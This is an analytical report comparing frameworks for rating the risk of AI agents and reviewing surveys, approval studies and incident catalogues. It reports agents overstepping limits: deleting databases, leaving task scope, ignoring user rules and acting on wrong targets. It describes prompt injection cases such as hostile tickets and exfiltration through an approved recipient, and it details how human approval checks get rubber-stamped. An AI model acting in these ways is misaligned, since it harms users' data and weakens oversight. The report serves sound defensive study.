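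Each tier adds duties to those below it. Owners of low-tier systems complete a checklist. The moderate tier adds monitoring, accuracy tests and a way to pass cases to a person, and the high tier adds human oversight, a tested off switch and an annual review. All owners must reclassify their systems as capabilities change. Stanford also records whether an agent serves one person, an internal workflow or people outside the university, because the main danger with personal assistants is data leaving the university, while with public-facing agents it is legal and reputational damage.

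In Stanford's scheme, a system belongs to a tier if it meets any of that tier's criteria, so one system can fit two tiers. A read-only agent, for example, could fit the low tier because of its actions and a higher one because of the data it reads. Stanford doesn't state which tier applies, though a cautious reviewer would choose the higher.

### Registers and rubrics

Two groups break an agent down much further, and both call the result ARC. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk and Capability framework from GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency. Reviewers list a system's components, its design and its capabilities, such as running code or making business transactions, then look these up in a register of 46 risks. Rating capabilities avoids the need for separate rules for every product, since a dozen search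 tools allow much the same actions and a single GitHub connector allows many different ones.

Reviewers score each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, but they don't score the system as a whole. The organisation sets a minimum for each, and a risk that reaches both minimums requires controls. Some controls are mandatory, others can be adapted, and the rest are recommendations for high-risk systems.

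Khoo and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports. Of 38 applicable risks, 10 reach the minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these lead to 17 controls. Prompt injection through a malicious website scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. A second hypothetical agent lets people who can't program build web applications. For this agent, 25 risks reach the minimums, partly because its company sets the minimum likelihood at 3. The researchers give the risk that the agent deletes a database a likelihood of 4, citing a real case in which Replit's agent did so.

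Setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood can exempt a rare catastrophe from explicit mitigation. With the research agent's settings, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no explicit mitigation, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would. The minimums also reflect each organisation's appetite for risk, so two companies can give a system identical scores but apply different controls. Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to update the register regularly as new threats and rules appear.

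The other ARC comes from the Responsible AI Institute. Reviewers using the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) score an agent system from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. Five concern what the agent can do and how far the effects spread: autonomy, the scope of its decisions, action authority, system reach and blast radius. Three concern data: its sensitivity, the harm from accumulating it and the paths by which it can leave. The other four are memory, reversibility, control over other agents, and whether actions feed into one another over time.

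A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high tier, and so does full autonomy on a separate five-level scale. The low tier calls for documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. The medium tier adds controls such as an off switch and closer monitoring, and the high tier can require outside validation, reports to regulators and board approval. Reviewers repeat the assessment when the agent's capabilities, tools or context change. A system of several agents gets the highest tier assigned to any of them.

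### Four ways to combine answers

An all-present rule raises an alarm only when an agent has every property on a list, as with Willison's trifecta. A counting rule, such as Meta's Rule of Two, sets a limit on how many properties the agent may have. A weighted average multiplies each score *s* by a weight *w* for its importance:

weighted average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A highest-score rule uses the worst answer and ignores the others.

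These rules can produce completely different answers about which agent is riskiest. The three invented agents below each have twelve scores from 1 to 5. The database agent scores 5 for irreversible actions and 1 for everything else. The handbook agent scores 2 for everything. The mail agent scores 4 for private data, untrusted content, outgoing messages and irreversible actions, and 1 for the rest.

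| Agent | Whole trifecta at 3 or more? | Number of scores at 3 or more | Equal-weight average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | No | 1 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Handbook agent | No | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Mail agent | Yes | 4 | 2.00 | 4 |

The database agent is the only one of the three with a score of 5, but its average is the lowest, at (11 × 1 + 5) / 12 = 1.33. The highest-score rule ranks it first. Counting ranks the mail agent first, and the all-present rule flags only that agent.

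Weighting the dimensions can correct the average only if the weights are extreme. For the database agent to score 3, the middle of the scale, irreversibility would need a weight *w* such that (11 + 5w) / (11 + w) = 3. This gives w = 11, as much weight as the other eleven dimensions combined.

The choice should depend on what the company wants from the rating. Using the highest score suits a team that wants to know the worst possible outcome, provided the scores measure severity. The all-present rule suits rating the risk of data theft, because an attacker needs every condition to be present, but it would miss the database agent's accident. An average or a count might rank tools well by the likelihood of an incident, but only incident data could show whether it does and which weights to use.

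Liu and colleagues defend the highest-score rule using a decision support system as an example. Its scores average 1.42, below their dividing line of 1.5, but it works with regulated medical or financial data, which scores 3. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. They also address the objection that such a strict rule could discourage useful products, replying that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards.

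They say they keep the average to separate the low tier from the medium one, but it can't affect the result. An agent is in the low tier only if all its scores are 1. It is in the medium tier if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier.

The low tier is therefore very small. A chatbot that remembers the current session scores 2 for memory and is at least medium. Of the seven illustrative agent profiles that Liu and colleagues publish, four are high, three are medium and none is low. Ratings will skew high under any scheme that uses the highest score across many dimensions. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of a top score, 27% of agents would be high on a three-dimension scheme (1 − 0.9³) and 72% on a twelve-dimension scheme (1 − 0.9¹²). Real scores are correlated, so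 the increase would usually be smaller, but a team that adds dimensions for thoroughness may end up with too many high ratings to decide where to start.

### One support agent under eight schemes

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent that starts work whenever a customer's ticket arrives. It reads the ticket, looks up accounts containing names, addresses and order histories, issues refunds and replies to the customer. The payment system limits each refund to $100, and nobody approves refunds or replies. Meta's rule would require supervision because the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can issue refunds.

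| Scheme | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | No score, and no fast approval | Anyone can write a ticket |
| OpenAI | No score; a large effect is possible unless total refunds have a limit | How much the agent can pay out before someone else decides |
| ASD's ACSC | Unsuitable, at least with access to all accounts | Whether the task is low-risk and non-sensitive |
| AWS | Scope 3 or 4 | Whether a customer's ticket counts as a person starting the agent |
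| Huang | 6 or 9 | Whether automatic refunds count as supervised |
| Stanford | Moderate or high | Whether it is a chatbot or a tool that acts on protected data |
| Khoo and colleagues | Controls for some risks and not others | The impact and likelihood of each risk |
| Liu and colleagues | High | It faces the public |

Four of the schemes give two possible results or leave a judgement to the reviewer because their categories don't quite fit the agent. In AWS's scheme, a person starts a Scope 3 agent, while a Scope 4 agent starts itself in response to events. The retailer's agent could fit either scope because a ticket is a request from a customer, but to the retailer it is an event. Huang gives 2 points for independence if people approve only high-risk operations. The agent therefore scores 3 × 2 = 6 if the retailer regards refunds below $100 as low-risk, or 3 × 3 = 9 if it regards the agent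 as fully autonomous. Stanford gives customer service chatbots as an example of the moderate tier, but its criteria for the high tier include tool calls that affect administrative data.

The results of Khoo and colleagues' method depend on the retailer's own estimates. Suppose the retailer uses the research agent's minimums, 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. It might score unauthorised transactions at 2 for impact, because of the $100 limit, and 4 for likelihood, so that risk would need no further controls. It might score the exposure of customer data at 4 and 4, and hostile instructions in tickets at 4 and 5, so both would require controls. Of the eight schemes, only this one gives different formal results for the refunds and the data.

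But refunds score low only if each one is considered separately. If a thousand fraudulent tickets each obtain $100 before anyone looks, the retailer loses $100,000. OpenAI's maximum completed effect reveals this risk because reviewers must find the next independent decision. The limit on each refund is an enforced control, but it doesn't cap the total. A daily limit across all refunds would cap losses at a set amount, such as $2,000 a day.

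The joint guidance includes a scenario about a very similar agent, which handles support tickets and retrieves account information. An attacker compromises a scheduling component from another supplier, and the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Limiting the support agent's own refunds would not have contained the damage, so a reviewer should also ask which other agents the support agent can reach.

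Changing one feature of the support agent at a time shows what each scheme measures. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $100 to $10,000, the AWS scope stays the same, a Huang score of 9 stays at 9, and the TrustX tier stays high. The increase would change Clinton's estimate of severity, OpenAI's maximum completed effect and the impact score under the Singaporean framework.

If the retailer instead requires a person to approve every refund and reply, the agent moves down to Scope 2 in AWS's scheme, and its score under Huang's formula falls to 3 × 1 = 3. It stays in the TrustX high tier because it still faces the public. OpenAI discusses a similar agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. It notes that approval can limit what the agent sends, but the agent will still have read sensitive records and could still disclose information by another permitted route.

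Now suppose only employees can write tickets. The answer about untrusted content in Clinton's scheme could change completely, and prompt injection would count as less likely under the Singaporean framework. But AWS's scopes and Huang's formula would give the same ratings, because neither includes the source of the agent's instructions. None of the twelve TrustX dimensions covers that source either, although Liu and colleagues discuss injection attacks at length in their introduction. The TrustX rating could still fall, because the agent would no longer face the public. Stanford tells its staff to treat retrieved text as untrusted, but this advice isn't part of its tier criteria.

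Four of the schemes that produce a rating have no direct way to record how easily a stranger can reach an agent. This is a serious omission if a company wants to use the ratings to predict attacks, because two agents with the same data and powers can differ greatly in how easy they are to reach.

### Validation and agreement between raters

A rating is of little use if it depends on who happens to do the review. The basic test is to have several people rate the same agents independently and compare their results. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because reviewers who rate most agents high will often agree by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

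kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each rate 80 of 100 agents high and 20 low, and agree on 70. If they assigned the same numbers of ratings at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of agents on average. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 perfect agreement. A highest-score rule that puts most agents in the top tier could easily produce this pattern.

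None of the schemes has a published test of this kind or a count of incidents among agents that reviewers had rated beforehand. Khoo and colleagues are the most explicit about this, describing the evidence for their framework as conceptual, with worked examples and "no empirical evaluation yet", in a table that compares it with three others. They say that a real example or academic study supports each entry in their register. Such evidence supports the claim that the risks exist, but not that reviewers can score them consistently or that the recommended controls work.

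Their worked examples also don't quite match the published register. The example for the application-building agent has 48 applicable risks, but the register lists only 46. Two of the research agent's ten relevant risks are numbered 53 and 54, which aren't in the register. The examples may come from a different version, but readers still can't fully reproduce the results, even if they agree with the scores.

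Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of TrustX ARC. They describe each score in detail to reduce this subjectivity, and they invite feedback on the wording. They present the scores in their seven profiles as illustrations, not as assessments of real systems.

The transaction agent profile shows how much a single judgement can change a rating. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as systems that can execute financial or commercial actions. For action authority, their rubric gives a 1 to read-only or advisory systems and a 3 to systems with full authority to execute transactions. Yet they give the transaction agent a 1, and its average of 1.25 puts it in the medium tier. A reviewer who applied the rubric literally would give it a 3 and put it in the high tier. The support agent raises the same question, because a reviewer could compare it with either the transaction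 profile or the high-tier profile for autonomous agents, whose examples include customer service agents that resolve tickets independently. Liu and colleagues advise rating the specific system instead of relying on its type.

The other schemes rest on experience and examples. Clinton draws on Anthropic's use of its own agents. AWS cites its work with customers and the wide adoption of an earlier matrix for generative AI, which suggests that people find such a tool convenient. Huang describes an organisation that gave an incident-response agent full autonomy after 18 months of validation, but he doesn't name the organisation or report any results. Stanford gives examples for its tiers but no test results, and the joint guidance uses hypothetical scenarios to illustrate the risks it describes.

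OpenAI recommends testing agents by putting malicious instructions into retrieved content and confirming that the team's controls prevent harm. These tests could show that an agent's blast radius is as small as the reviewer believed, but not whether agents with a large blast radius have more incidents.

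## Surveys and usage records: how many agents are rated high, and how approval works in practice

Like highest-score rules, a check for the lethal trifecta may flag too many agents to help with triage. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agent products and found the full trifecta in 98.

All three list Adversa AI, which sells AI security, as an affiliation. Their contributors come from organisations such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and NIST. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* called the work an "independent assessment", but Adversa has a commercial interest in buyers being worried.

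### How Adversa scored the products

The products fall into ten classes, such as coding agents, browser agents and agents that run business processes. Each needed at least two of four abilities: acting autonomously, using tools, remembering across sessions and breaking a task into steps. Adversa AI left out products that only chat. According to its *AIRQ Introduction*, AI software collects public evidence, such as vendors' documents and published vulnerabilities, and calculates the scores. People then review any results the software flags and approve the final set. The scores apply to each product's documented default settings.

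Every product gets three scores:

- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, measures how easily someone could compromise the agent. It is a weighted sum of ten factors, including outside data, memory and tool execution.
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10, measures the damage a compromised agent could do. Unlike OpenAI's effective blast radius, it leaves most controls to a separate score.
- Defence (D), from 0 to 15, adds up five kinds of control, each worth up to 3 points.

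Published attacks raise the attack surface score, and a documented real-world incident adds 2 points to the relevant factor. Testing this score against past incidents would therefore be partly circular, because some of those incidents were used to calculate it.

Of the products with a large attack surface, 40 had weak defences and only 11 had strong ones. The second number is low partly because of how Adversa scores evidence. A control that only the vendor has documented can score at most 2 out of 3, and one that Adversa has to infer from the product's design can score at most 1. Neelou and colleagues say that 83% of claimed defences have no public evidence. That gives buyers good reason to ask questions, but some of those defences may work well.

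Adversa also combines the three scores into one:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score is supposed to be better. With a defence score of 7, which Adversa considers adequate, the result equals the blast radius, B. An adequately defended agent with a blast radius of 2 scores 2, which Adversa's reading guide labels "Critical Risk". An agent with no defences, an attack surface of 5 and a blast radius of 8 scores 8 × 5 / 10 = 4, or "Medium Risk". Adversa designed the score to reward well-defended capability and penalise limited capability. That could help a buyer looking for a powerful product, but a team using the score to decide which agents to review first could easily get the order backwards.

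### What 98% does to triage

Adversa AI wrote in its launch announcement that 98% of the products "ship critically vulnerable out of the box", but by its own guide, the attack surface scores of at least 47 of the 100 products are medium risk. Any product with the trifecta gets an attack surface score of at least 4.8, however good its defences. Forty-nine products scored below 5, and at most two of those lacked the trifecta, so at least 47 scored between 4.8 and 5. The score therefore hardly distinguishes these products from one another.

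The report also defines the trifecta's third property inconsistently. The scoring method requires a way to send data outside, while the passage giving the 98% figure refers to the ability to execute tools. An agent that runs programs on an isolated machine meets only the looser definition, so the figure for the trifecta as Willison defined it could be lower.

A yes-or-no flag tells a reviewer most when half of all agents have it. If a share q of agents have the flag, the information it carries, in bits, is:

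−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

A reviewer can get at most 1 bit of information from the flag when q is 0.5, and at most about 0.14 bits when q is 0.98. This limit applies to information about anything, including future incidents.

The same limit appears in the likelihood ratio. Suppose 980 of the invented company's 1,000 deployments have the flag, including all 20 that have incidents. The flag then also covers 960 of the 980 harmless deployments. The positive likelihood ratio is 1 / (960/980), or about 1.02, and a flagged deployment's chance of an incident rises from 2% to 2.04%. At the same rate, a company with 200 agents could treat four as low risk with some confidence, but the flag would not help it rank the other 196.

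When incidents are rare, a flag that covers a share q of deployments can't have a likelihood ratio much above 1/q. To match the ratio of 3.7 from the earlier example, a flag could cover at most about 27% of deployments.

The best reply is that Adversa rated products as shipped, and companies don't have to run them that way. If a security team blocked outgoing traffic or removed access to private data in half its deployments, the trifecta would again separate one half from the other, and the highest possible ratio would be about 2. Neelou and colleagues advise scoring each agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has configured it. They say the two scores for one platform can differ by more than the scores for different classes of agent. Customers can also make matters worse by adding connectors and switching off approval. A company therefore can't use the 98% figure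 to work out how many of its own deployments have all three properties.

Independent measurements of these properties are scarce. Rapid7, another security vendor, studied servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. It found that most of the servers were low risk individually and that the danger came from combinations. For example, a database query tool used alongside software that coordinates several tools could let an attacker steal data unnoticed. This is compatible with Adversa's figure, since a finished product usually combines many tools.

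### Whether tool execution explains blast radius

Neelou and colleagues recommend that reviewers first ask whether the agent executes tools and whether it does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the software can reach. They report that tool execution alone "explains 76% of blast radius variance", or about three quarters of the statistical variation between products. *The AI risk quadrant for agents* (Sergey, 2026), a summary on Adversa's website, attributes the 76% to tool execution and sandboxing together.

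But Adversa calculates blast radius from six factors, not from records of damage. Code execution and network access have a weight of 20% each, while file access, credentials, autonomous action and access to deployment systems have 15% each. An agent that can run code only in a sandbox scores 1 out of 4 for code execution, and one with the user's full command line scores 3. Both recommended questions therefore cover things already counted in the score they are meant to explain.

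It is possible to estimate how much of the 76% this overlap could produce by itself. Take code execution as a stand-in for tool execution, and suppose that the six factors vary equally and independently of one another. Code execution would then explain this share of the variance:

0.20² / (2 × 0.20² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.04 / 0.17 ≈ 24%

The remainder must come from positive correlation between the factors. If every pair had a correlation of about 0.69, the share would be 76%.

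So the finding is partly circular, but it probably also reflects a real pattern, since products that run code tend to have access to files, networks and credentials too. A reviewer with time for only one question could reasonably ask whether the product runs code. The correlation may be inflated, though, because the same AI software scored all the factors from the same documents. A correlation between scores also doesn't show that agents that execute tools have more incidents. The report's estimate that sandboxing reduces residual risk by a factor of about 2.6 is derived from scores too, so it has the same limitation.

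### How people handle approval requests

Meta's rule allows an agent to hold all three properties if a person approves its actions. If most products ship with all three, their safety depends heavily on whether people notice a bad request. Most of the evidence on this concerns coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Careful users could also produce rates this high. If 3% of requests were dangerous and users rejected exactly those, they would approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but they can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

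A better test includes requests that a careful person would refuse. A research vendor hired by Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

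Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product, which now lets software make most of these decisions by default. That software blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful.

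If the testers are treated as a filter, the chance that they approve a dangerous request (p) is 0.864. The chance that a person like them approves at least one of two independent dangerous requests is 98%. The software's p is 0.11, so its chance of approving at least one is about 21% for two requests and 69% for ten. Neither filter comes close to the guarantee that removing a connection provides.

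People judge approval requests better when they have more information and expect trouble. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked each of 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, but hostile text has led the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, whom the user has approved. Each of four groups of 20 volunteers saw a different display.

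| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

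Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The advantage of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the adjusted 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

Volunteers who saw only the short description still rejected 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers rejected. The requests were different, but a likely reason for the gap is that half the requests in Hossain's study were unsafe, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to real work.

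Better displays also take longer to review. Someone who handles 200 requests a day would spend about 54 minutes on them at 16.3 seconds each, and about 111 minutes at 33.2 seconds. A company that wants careful approval probably has to ask for it rarely, and only for actions with serious consequences.

Many users respond to frequent approval requests by switching them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative requests in 31, with some overlap. One such request was for permission to run a setup script, which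 looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Like other lists of incidents, these reports leave out the cases that went well.

Adversa's scoring accounts for this habit. If a user can bypass a product's approval system in one step, the product gets at most 1 out of 3 for controls on its actions, however detailed its permissions are. The usage figures suggest this rule is sensible for any rating that gives credit for human approval.

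Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not significantly less likely to say this than the rest (61% against 67%). Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

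Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who delegate the most may also follow news about agents most closely, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

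The sample was not representative, and developers may not know their own habits well. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that research on how agents can deceive people needs to observe behaviour as well as ask about attitudes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) used code review logs to follow 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined. The researchers interpret this as habituation. The agents' changes did not get smaller, which suggests they did not become easier to review, but reviewers may also have learned that a particular agent was usually right. Reviewing a finished change also differs from approving a command that takes effect immediately.

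Anthropic also compared outcomes by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where software decided what to approve. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

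A rating should not drop simply because a deployment has an approval step. A reviewer can ask how many requests each person gets in a session, what the requests show, and whether users can switch them off. The security team could also insert an occasional harmless test request, as Anthropic's vendor did, to find out how many its staff catch.

### What company surveys can show

Surveys of organisations cover more kinds of agent than the studies of developers, but in much less detail. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* gives the main figures from a briefing by the consortium behind AIUC-1, a security standard for AI agents. More than 40 security executives contributed to the briefing. Eighty percent of the organisations surveyed reported risky behaviour by agents, including unauthorised access to systems and improper exposure of data.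 Only 21% of executives said they had complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use and data access. The briefing also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY, which found that 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures.

The EY figure covers AI failures in general, so it doesn't measure how much agents contributed. The 80% figure is about agents, but the risky behaviour may not have harmed anyone. Vectra AI's *AI agent security* cites a 2025 survey of 353 organisations in which 80% said their agents had taken unintended actions. If the briefing used the same survey, the two 80% figures are the same piece of evidence.

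The share of organisations that had an incident is also a poor measure of the risk of a single agent. Suppose that 80% of companies have at least one incident in a year, and that incidents strike agents independently. Each agent then has about a 15% chance of an incident if every company runs 10 agents, but only about 1.6% if every company runs 100. The same survey result can therefore hide a roughly ninefold difference in risk per agent.

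Organisations with good logs notice more incidents, which also distorts comparisons between organisations. The published figures don't link incidents to the ratings agents had beforehand, so they can't be used to test whether a rating predicts incidents.

In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term study had yet compared incident rates at organisations that use technically specific frameworks with rates at those that rely on broader governance. He said the field was "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". His lab contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing and he co-founded a security company, Virtue AI, so he had no obvious reason to understate the evidence for technically specific frameworks.

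Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, published that August, is a small step in this direction, but it covers two ways of approving actions within one product, not organisations that rate their agents differently. The kind of study Koyejo described would also need reliable records of what agents had done, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

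## Incident catalogues: which properties were present when harm occurred

Surveys of organisations count incidents but give little detail about each one. Incident catalogues describe individual events, often including what the agent was doing, whether there was an attacker and what the harm was, so they can be used to check whether harm occurs where a reviewer asking the three questions would expect it. The two most detailed catalogues of agent incidents seem to conflict on how often attackers cause the harm, mainly because they count different things.

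### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues compiled their catalogue, ROGUE-AI, to supply cases for experiments that rebuild reported incidents offline. In six rounds of web searches, carried out mostly by language-model agents, they found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. To qualify, an incident had to involve an agent using a tool in a way that either did damage or gave an attacker what they wanted from a victim. The catalogue includes attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products but excludes attacks on research prototypes.

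A checking agent compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own investigation. It confirmed 168 reports as recorded and 76 after correcting details such as dates or amounts. It couldn't confirm 7, and another 2 conflicted with their sources. In one of those, a headline attributed the deletion of a Swedish television show's finished season to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

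Wang and colleagues kept 199 of the 244 verified incidents. They included an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and they could reproduce the incident without training a model. They left out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did what its malicious owner wanted. Only 29 of the 199 rest on news reports alone.

Two language models from different vendors labelled each incident from a summary, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.65, on whether the agent's decision caused the harm, to 0.88, on the type of attacker. One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in all of them. The third model also relabelled the 72 incidents with real-world harm without access to the earlier labels, and its labels differed on whether there was an attacker in 6.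 Even if all 6 had hidden attackers, 56 of the 72 would still have had none.

The causes of real-world harm differ greatly from the causes in the catalogue as a whole:

| Root cause | What went wrong | All 199 incidents | 72 with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent obeyed text from an untrusted source (prompt injection) | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact step that a human process would have checked or limited | 27 | 21 |
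| Goal overreach | It left the scope of its task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | These include malicious tools and false statements that someone relied on | 30 | 9 |

Most of the prompt injections were researchers' demonstrations. Researchers demonstrated 89 attacks on released products, of which 76 were prompt injections. These disclosed data in 44 cases and changed systems without authorisation in 27. The remaining incidents are 28 from vendors' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.

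Several things could explain why prompt injection is common in demonstrations and rare in the wild. Vendors often fix a flaw once a researcher reports it, so some demonstrations may have prevented real attacks. Criminals may also have easier ways to steal data, or their attacks on agents may go unnoticed. The demonstrations are good evidence of what an attacker could do, which matters to a team worried about the worst case, but weak evidence of how often attackers do it.

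Real-world harm was mostly connected with what agents could change. Data loss was the most common kind, with 32 of the 72 incidents, while data disclosure accounted for 10. Wrong targets and unchecked authority together caused 44. These labels are a poor way to count agents with too much power, because the labellers chose unchecked authority only if no other cause fitted. An agent that deletes the wrong database is counted under wrong target even if nothing limited its power to delete.

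The catalogue contains 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77, or from about 1 a month to nearly 8, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more prone to accidents, but the counts can't separate this from companies' greater use of agents or from any increase in reporting by journalists and vendors.

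### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. Every record needs a source they could open and a quotation from it. One person made or approved the initial labels, and a second checked them all. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often independent reviewers would agree. The researchers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

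The registry records separately how an event became public and whether it harmed a real party:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an observed attack, attempt or misuse) | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure (no adversary supplied the trigger) | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw in a released product | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

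The 92 safety failures include destructive commands, unrequested publications and control failures in physical machines. Security tests can miss such failures. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, includes an attacker's instruction in every test, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong folder.

Kumar and colleagues also label how independently each system acted. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, the share with realised harm was 8% for both assistants and systems that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The researchers decline to treat this as strong support for rating autonomous agents as riskier, for reasons that are clear from their detailed counts.

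| Autonomy in the event | Records | Attacks, misuse and safety failures | All records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval needed | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The share of records with realised harm closely follows the share that came from real events rather than research. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 are disclosed flaws or demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. Among the attacks, misuse and safety failures, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems, but only 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous ones.

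Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, because the way an event became public nearly determines whether it involved harm, and adjusting for it would hide most of any real difference. The researchers say that comparing within disclosure types is not a causal adjustment. Also, only two real events involved systems that needed approval.

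The autonomy label also differs from a rating given before launch because it reflects how independently the agent acted during the event, rather than how independently it was allowed to act.

### Why the catalogues disagree about attackers

ROGUE-AI and the registry define "in the wild" differently, so their counts cannot be compared directly. ROGUE-AI uses the phrase for any harm to a real party, and lists 10 such incidents with an attacker and 62 without. The registry uses it only for attacks and misuse, and puts accidents in a separate category. It has 110 records "in the wild", 92 of them with realised harm.

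The registry also covers more kinds of event than ROGUE-AI, which only includes cases where a language-model agent took the harmful action. In 69 of the registry's records the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on the system's output. The registry also includes 44 records of failures, such as those of perception and planning, in physical machines that don't use generative AI. Harm occurred in 43 of them.

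A fairer comparison uses only the registry's 336 records in which a generative system acted. In these records, attacks and misuse caused realised harm in 44 cases, down from 92 without this restriction, and safety failures did so in 34. Attacks and misuse still account for 56% of the harmful events in these two categories, compared with 14% in ROGUE-AI.

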